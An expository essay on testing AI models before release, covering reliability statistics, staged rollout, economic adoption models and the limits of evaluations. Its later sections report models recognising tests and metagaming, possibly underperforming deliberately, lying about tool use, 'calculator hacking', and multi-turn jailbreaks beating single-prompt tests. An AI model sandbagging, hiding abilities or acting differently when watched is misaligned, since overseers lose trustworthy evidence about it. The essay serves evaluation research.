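A developer can use the same calculation to write a stopping rule. The rule needs an observable warning sign, such as an agent trying to use a permission it does not have. Suppose a hazardous model would do this once in 1,000 tasks and a safe one once in 10,000. If the estimated chance of a hazard starts at 10%, about 570 tasks without an incident would bring it below 6.25%. A single incident multiplies the odds of a hazard by ten, so an incident on the first task would raise the chance to 53%. The developer would then need about 3,100 tasks without a second incident before release became worthwhile.

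Stopping a trial and refusing release are separate decisions. Because a trial at 1% exposure carries little expected harm, it may be worth continuing when the chance of a hazard is still too high for release. It should stop once the expected harm from continuing exceeds the value of what the developer could still learn. That can happen after bad results, or after good results that are already clear enough that further testing would only delay a useful product. A single event may also be so harmful that the developer should halt the trial before working out the probabilities.

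The rule should be fixed beforehand because incidents are easy to explain away. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing, noting that people under deadline pressure dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and then work to justify the dismissal. A developer that has written "halt after one unauthorised access attempt" can still carry on after an attempt, but it has to admit that it is breaking its own rule. The rule should also say when the trial ends, because a developer that can keep extending a trial will eventually have an incident-free fortnight to report.

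### What a clean record shows

Many first tests will produce no serious failures. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for interpreting such a record.

Suppose that every task has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

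(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

Suppose an agent completes 50,000 tasks in a trial without a serious failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/50,000, or 6 in every 100,000 tasks. If the company then releases the agent and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, the trial result is compatible with anything from zero to 600 serious failures a day, and the company can't tell from the trial alone where in that range the true number lies. To lower the bound to one failure a day, it would need 30 million tasks without a serious failure, which is three days of general use.

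One failure in the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 950 a day in this example, which may be a smaller increase than the people running the trial expect. The size of the trial matters far more. Even with no failures, a trial with 100 users can rule out only harms that affect more than about 3% of users.

Whether these figures are good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Six hundred lost restaurant bookings a day would be a nuisance the company could pay for, but six hundred emptied bank accounts would be a scandal. A developer should decide how many failures it could accept after release and choose the size of the trial accordingly, rather than run a trial of a convenient size and report that nothing went wrong.

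### What breaks the rule

The rule of three is often too generous, because its assumptions are hard to meet.

Tasks may not be independent. Suppose the 50,000 tasks came from 500 customers who each gave the agent 100, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on how each customer's accounts are set up. The company then has only 500 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures a day. Real dependence is usually partial, so the right bound lies between this one and the one that assumes independence. Recruiting more customers would help more than collecting extra tasks from the same ones.

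The people who use the model after the trial may differ from those who took part in it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that what matters to a user is how reliable a model is on that user's task, not how accurate it is on average. If the trial recruited only programmers and 1% of general use consists of medical questions, the clean record sets no upper limit on the failure rate for those 100,000 questions a day. One remedy is to estimate reliability separately for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine-learning components in safety-related systems. This takes a lot of data. Dividing 50,000 tasks equally among 50 situations leaves 1,000 for each, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in each situation.

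A model may also behave differently when it recognises that people are watching. Adding more monitored tasks to the trial doesn't solve this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when watched. The developer has to make the trial harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or keep the same monitoring after release so that the model always runs under the conditions tested.

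Some failures also go unnoticed. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 1,200 a day. If the company changes the model during the trial, the earlier results come from a different system. A company that fixes a fault after every failure and restarts the count will eventually get a clean run, possibly just by luck.

### Testing for very high reliability

The shortage of evidence is much worse where even one failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

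Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability watches it run for T hours without failing. If failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, Bayesian reasoning puts the chance of another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years with only one copy.

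By the same formula, the agent with 50,000 clean tasks has an even chance of completing the next 50,000 cleanly. At 10 million tasks a day, its customers would run that many in about seven minutes.

An observer who already has good reason to trust a program can draw a stronger conclusion. But when the test is short, nearly all of the final confidence comes from that initial trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer must already believe essentially that before the test begins.

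They found that each of the other kinds of evidence a developer might offer helps less than one would hope. Removing faults makes software more reliable, but the common faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data from one command and control system, testing about 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce new faults, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

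A good track record is weak evidence too. If a company's development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion about it should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has released eight models without a disaster could therefore claim a 90% chance of releasing the ninth without one. The remaining 10% equals the chance of a hazard that made release unjustified in the worked case. This estimate also assumes that the ninth model is much like the other eight, which is doubtful if the company is advertising a new capability.

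Backup systems help, but less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task once in a million tasks. In experiments with programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, the combined reliability was much lower than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. A developer that uses one AI model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if it trained both on similar data.

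Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggested designing the surroundings to reduce reliance on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms where they needed greater reliability. A spending limit on an AI agent follows the same principle if the bank enforces it.

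Computers have become much faster since then, and a developer can now run millions of simulated tasks cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument after 20 years and accepted that simulation had eased the statistical problem. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing could prove, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. If a requirement is beyond that limit, they thought society could set a less demanding one, at least early in a system's life, and argue openly about whether the risk is acceptable. That seems more honest than overstating the technical evidence, and it is close to what a developer asks for when it proposes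 a first test.

### Building confidence in stages

Companies often start with limited use and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. Reliability researchers have used a method called conservative Bayesian inference to try to work out when this is sound. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the rest of the calculation is based on the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

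*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain of a claim about how often a system fails. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. The most pessimistic assumption is that the system always fails if the claim is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next task is then about 1%, a hundred times the claimed maximum. Almost all of that 1% comes from the expert's doubt, so reducing the doubt is more useful than claiming a lower failure rate.

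Evidence from use can reduce it. Among the starting beliefs that *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists for this method is some confidence that the system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the relevant way. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident of this and knows nothing about how often the system fails if it is not perfect. Let q be that unknown failure rate. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next t are also clean is

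[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor then looks for the value of q that minimizes this probability. A very high failure rate would almost certainly have shown up already, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next t tasks, so the worst case lies in between. If t equals n, the worst case is a 97.4% chance of no failure. If t is a tenth of n, it is 99.6%. After 50,000 clean tasks, the assessor could therefore defend running 5,000 more with a risk of failure of at most 0.4%, or 50,000 more with a risk of at most 2.6%. An assessor with no prior opinion could give only even odds that the next 50,000 tasks would be free of failures.

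Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how each stage of deployment depends on a conservative lower bound on the chance that the cars will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. Early stages are small to limit the risk, and each safe stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. The procedure therefore doesn't require proof at the outset that the cars will be safe for their whole working life.

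This is probably the best mathematical argument for a gradual first test, but it rests on strong assumptions. The initial confidence must come from outside the trial, such as from a proof or a long record with similar systems. Each stage must resemble the last in its users, tasks and surroundings, and somebody must notice every relevant failure. The system must also stay the same. Researchers have extended the method to cars whose software changes, but part of that work assumes that the change is an improvement, which is what a tester would want to check.

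It is usually absurd to be confident that a general-purpose AI model is perfect, since such models make mistakes every day. But it can be reasonable to be confident that a model will never fail in one specific way, if something outside the model prevents that failure. A developer might be 90% sure that an agent can never spend more than $200, because the bank refuses larger payments. The developer has no comparable reason to be 90% sure that the agent will never send a cruel email.

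### Learning by waiting, by testing and by using

Economists have also asked how fast a whole society should adopt a technology while people are still learning whether it is harmful. Their answers range from waiting decades to adopting it immediately, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is proportional to the current chance of a disaster, how quickly it would arrive and the chance of being unable to switch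 back.

In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and the average wait for one, if it is coming, is 20 years. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth advantage is 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it is 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because the damage in their model grows with the technology's power, and because faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption.

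This caution comes from two assumptions. The first is that some sectors may be unable to switch back. If every sector always could, the expected loss in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would be zero and there would be no reason to hold back. The second is that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology, so they learn as much by waiting as by trying it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that people might learn something from early use, and leave experiments in a few sectors to later research.

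*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces the second assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so it is zero if nobody uses the technology and 100% if everybody does.

Suppose the figures from the worked case apply in each of two equally weighted periods. Full release loses 60 on average in the first period but reveals whether the capability is hazardous. The developer can then withdraw it if it is hazardous and continue if it isn't, which is worth 90 in the second period. The total is 30, so immediate full release is better than never releasing. A trial at 1% exposure would detect a hazard only 1% of the time and would be useless. But if nobody could withdraw the capability, full release would lose another 60 in the second period, and it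 would be best never to release it.

Gans compares both ways of learning with a case where people can't learn anything. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm even without further evidence.

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
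| From laboratory work or waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Gans's rule for continuing after a first period without observed harm is a stopping rule like the one described above. People should continue only while the updated chance of harm is below the ratio of benefit to damage, which is again 6.25% in the worked case. Gans also finds that, when people learn from use and can undo adoption, preparing to limit the damage weakens the case for adopting quickly in order to learn, because discovering a harm early is less useful if it would do little damage anyway.

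*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer who can test a system on a limited group before releasing it to everybody. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information, but with diminishing returns, and a parameter in the model determines how quickly they diminish. Suppose only a test on the whole population is certain to be informative. A test on 1% of the population might then have a 63% chance of being informative under one value of the parameter and a 10% chance under another. If returns did not diminish, the chance would be 1%, as in Gans's model. The case for a small trial therefore depends on how much use it takes for the harm to show, which a developer may not know beforehand.

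Developers in their model are also more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Taxes fail in the model because the regulator can't set one that corrects for a belief it can't see, and a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong won't worry much about paying for harm later. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro propose that the regulator either allow release or require a limited test, then use the results to choose between general release and withdrawal. A 2023 version of the paper recommended compulsory testing together with liability for harm. The recommendation has changed along with the model, so the details aren't settled, but both versions include a limited test.

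A developer may also want to go too fast because other people bear most of the harm, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If the company in the worked case would pay only a tenth of the damage, immediate release would be worth 75 to it while costing society 60. The better trial would be worth only about 8 to the company, compared with 55 to society. A delay of a few months could easily cost the company more than 8, and it would then skip the trial.

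None of these models fits every harm from AI, because harms differ in how they appear and whether anyone can undo them. A shopping agent's payment errors should show up in a small pilot, and the company can refund customers. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people adapt, such as a change in how students learn once everyone has a chatbot. A small pilot may miss those too. The hardest case is a harm that appears only with mass use and that nobody can reverse. A small trial would probably show no problem whether or not the harm was real, so a developer worried about it would need some other reason to go ahead.

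## What tests of the model alone can predict

A developer worried about a harm that a small trial would miss may seek reassurance from tests of the model alone, which involve no customers or bystanders. If the model fails every dangerous task, the developer may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and is safe for people to start using. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and researchers have recently measured how badly some of them can fail.

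### From a failed task to a missing ability

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model that fails a task might succeed with other tools, other instructions or more attempts. OpenAI accepts this for its own tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that no capability test can set an upper bound. In an earlier paper, they argued that a developer's safety case should state and justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. The table lists the main assumptions.

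| Assumption | Needed for conclusions about | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have thought of every important route to harm | This model | A model trained partly on genetic data spots a biological threat that no expert had considered |
| A model that fails the substitute task would fail the real one | This model | The real setting allows an approach that the test ruled out |
| Nobody will get more out of the model than the testers did | This model | An attacker writes better software for the model to work through |
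| Milder warning abilities appear before dangerous ones | Future models | One improvement in training produces both at once |
| The developer tests often enough to catch the warning | Future models | The dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test |

Whether anyone can outdo the testers depends on who is trying. Testers have advantages over an amateur criminal, because they can use a version of the model that was not trained to refuse and can train it further on the dangerous task. Anyone who steals the model's weights gets the same advantages, which is why, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, this kind of evaluation also depends on the company's computer security. A government's hackers may be more skilled than the testers.

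The assumption is weakest when the danger comes from the model itself. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might use abilities that no tester discovered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Further training can bring out a hidden ability if people have examples of it to train on, but they have no examples of a kind of security flaw that nobody has found yet.

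Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations do not provide strong evidence that an ability is absent. This seems too sweeping when applied to modest claims. If skilled people spend months failing to get a model to do something, an amateur who tries for a weekend will probably fail too. How strongly a failure suggests that the ability is absent depends on the detection rate from the worked case, which is how often the test would catch the ability if it were there.

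Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the same reasoning to tests for misalignment. A developer can't calculate the detection rate of these tests from its records, because the records don't include the faults that the tests missed. The developer could plant faults in a model and count how many its testers find, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### How hard the testers try

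Barnett and Thiergart's main example of weak elicitation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data into parts of a computer's memory that should be out of reach. When a project called Naptime gave it better scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone relying on the original score would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with a model already on sale.

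That was in 2024, and the problem persisted as developers gained experience. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of developers' published results, describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough for that increase, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73.

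Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things. A programmer who can run eight versions of a program and keep the one that works benefits from all eight attempts, while someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one gains little more than they would from a single attempt. Since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, allowing several attempts is the better test for dangerous hacking ability. The same review criticises Meta for claiming that its evaluations ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities. The evaluations could not have shown this, although the model did lack those capabilities.

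Developers sometimes recognise the problem themselves. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a February 2026 commentary on that Anthropic model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests), discusses a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic had less confidence in the result because it judged that it had elicited the model's abilities only weakly, and it had no replacement test. Anthropic also used a model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberate underperformance. According to the commentary, this check relies on the tested model revealing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back.

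A developer could make its results easier to judge by reporting how the score changes with more attempts, time and money. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, they haven't found the model's limit. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, although Naptime shows that a new tool can raise it again.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at the policy research centre CSET who trained as a biologist, offers a simple way to check this in AI tests. She recalls the two questions her graduate-school journal club asked of each study: what did the scientists measure, and what claims does that support? *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, addresses a similar concern. Its recommendations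 include defining the thing to be measured, measuring only that, preparing for models that have already seen the questions, and analysing the errors.

Biological evaluations show how hard it is to predict danger from tests of the model alone. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted the biological evaluations that developers described in documents about their models. Automatically marked closed questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI defends such questions because outsiders can read examples and compare scores between companies. The results that outsiders can interpret most easily therefore come from tests that, like OpenAI's written questions about making a biological threat, involve no laboratory work.

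Construct validity also matters for tests of behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to cause harm, from capability tests, which measure what it can do. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on safety evaluations, so the claim depends on how well those evaluations measure that propensity.

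One common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model turns down. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would get a perfect refusal score but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Anthropic recommends also counting the harmless requests a model refuses, so that a developer can't improve the score just by making the model less useful.

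### One question or a whole conversation

Anthropic's other main complaint is about single-prompt tests. People often extract harmful information gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In the company's example, reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam presents the plan little by little as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to target vulnerable people.

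In Anthropic's proposed test, one AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can take a different course each time, as it would with a real person. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

Cisco, which sells computer security products, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single harmful prompts and with attacks over several turns. CFO Dive, a business news site, reports that the single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and the attacks over several turns between 8% and 88%.

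Some of the increase could simply reflect the number of replies. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing at each reply, it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten replies, even if repeated requests don't make it more likely to fail at any one of them. Developers should therefore report how long their test conversations are. The danger is the same either way, since a fraudster can send ten messages.

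Arithmetic can't explain all of Cisco's results, however. The two scores differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and in both directions. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on 34% of single prompts but only 8% of longer attacks, the lowest rate in the group. A customer choosing by single-prompt scores would have rejected the model that best resisted longer attacks. No standard correction for longer conversations would account for these differences, so developers need to run both tests.

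Conversations with a simulated user are still proxies for real ones. A model playing a fraudster may be less patient or inventive than a person who stands to make money. Testers usually need another model to judge the conversations, because there are too many for people to read. Business Standard lists some of Anthropic's concerns about such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for models from the judge's own company. A judge may also mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also gives harmful instructions. Anthropic recommends checking these judges against human experts.

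### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional evaluations with its behaviour in real conversations. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how people oversee or score it).

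| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The figures in the lower two rows for traditional tests come from alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating. The classification row also covers ordinary tests of coding and mathematics. The copy recognised these mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

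A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that awareness. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models do act on it by looking at their internal activity during simulated scenarios. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

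cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. This is a fair complaint, because a developer needs to know the direction of the effect. If awareness makes a model more careful, test results are too optimistic. If the model treats the test as a game with no real victims, they may be too pessimistic.

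OpenAI has found a case where awareness of being tested seems to make test results look worse. Its *How we measure alignment* compares models' responses to warnings in tests and in similar real situations. Models with high rates of metagaming respected the warnings more often in real use than in tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, and its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings.

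That result can't reassure a developer about every other behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it also plans to keep other safety arguments that don't depend on those tests.

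### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has gone further with a method called deployment simulation, which uses real conversations to try to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, then asked which would be cheaper over three years. The researchers remove identifying information, delete everything after the second question, and have the new model answer it instead. They repeat this with a random sample of conversations to preview how the new model would respond to ordinary users.

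An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They choose a marking procedure for each kind, which in this study was a set of instructions to another AI model. The forecast for each kind is the share of answers that the procedure flags. After release, the researchers apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

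The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hateful writing or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about the use of tools. The real sample contained about 700,000 conversations from the two weeks beginning a week after release.

The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the results. The main analysis uses these later forecasts. The researchers could not have fitted them to the results, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would not have had them.

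### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The main comparison was with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that previously made a model misbehave and cover nine kinds of forbidden content. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts tests.

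Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the older tests. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers worked out the others after the fact for earlier releases. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the test could not predict any change. This is a weakness, but a different one from predicting the wrong direction. When small changes are included, the simulation's lead narrows, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16 for the older tests. The evidence favours the simulation, but the number of cases is small.

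Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are nearly a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common from the rare will have a high correlation.

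A better test is whether the simulation beats the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). A few examples, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show why.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
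|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would have been useful to know before release. But it also predicted that the model would fabricate facts half as often as before, and the model actually did so more often.

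To combine such results, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour a probability p, and it occurs K times in N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower penalty is better, and errors about common behaviours count for more because the penalty depends on the number of occurrences. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and its error on calculator hacking left it with a slightly higher penalty overall. It would have had the lower penalty if fabricated facts had been excluded. The overall result depends heavily on a few behaviours, and one release isn't enough to show which forecasting method is better.

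Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than assuming the previous rate would hold in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is relevant because developers care most about large changes, but it favors the simulation, since a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 cases. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't choose the better method for each.

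Whether the simulation forecasts rates better than the older tests is also unsettled. The simulation did better for six of the nine kinds of content, and the final analysis gives p = 0.047. But the researchers corrected an error in the older tests' forecasts after seeing the real results, and they warn against treating the finding as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, gave a weaker result (p = 0.13).

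The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Calculator hacking is minor, but the same error with a dangerous behaviour could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

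The researchers partly traced the cause by having GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in real user conversations. The mix of questions was therefore right, and any difference had to come from the simulation itself. Most of the large errors remained. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the technical set-up for generating replies, which they have since fixed. Forecasting a later release would show whether the fix works.

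Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before release. However, they ran this audit after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team designed that audit to detect any kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming it would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

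On evaluation awareness, the simulation has a clear advantage over traditional tests. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones. The other two measures were also within a factor of 2.6 of their real rates. One would expect this from a method that uses real users' words.

Outsiders can try a version of this exercise with public data. Williams and colleagues did so using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for an independent auditor to question a developer's claims, though probably not to overrule them.

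OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so the method can't predict rare disasters. A million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The researchers propose oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, but that requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

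### When the ability is new

Deployment simulation works best when a model replaces a similar one and people use it in much the same way. Users of GPT-5.4 asked for many of the same things as users of GPT-5.2, so the old conversations predicted the new ones well. A forecast of no change is also more accurate when use stays similar, which partly explains why that forecast was so hard to beat.

Before the first test of a new capability, replaying old conversations can miss the errors that the capability makes possible. For the agent that can answer its users' email and spend their money, the company's old conversations would include many requests to draft a message to a supplier. Replaying them would show whether the new model writes a rude or inaccurate draft. It would not show whether the agent sends the message to the wrong supplier or pays a fraudulent invoice, because users of the old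 model had no reason to ask it to send messages or pay invoices. Sampling ten times as many old conversations would not help, since none of them would contain those requests.

People also change how they use a product as they learn what it can do. Someone who used to check every draft may stop reading them after a month without mistakes. The simulation regenerates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how the user would react to a mistake or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but those experiments concerned a chatbot. Their main study excluded file attachments, business accounts and OpenAI's Codex coding agent. They also caution that the results don't show the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

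### Simulating the tools

The researchers have a partial answer for agents, whose next step often depends on what a tool returns, such as the contents of a file or the result of a web search. They had another language model imitate the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

The test used about 120,000 past Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.5 tried a command that needed no outside resources, the imitating model could run it on the copied code and return the real result.

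To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about what guessing would produce. When they simulated GPT-5.4 in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in its real sessions.

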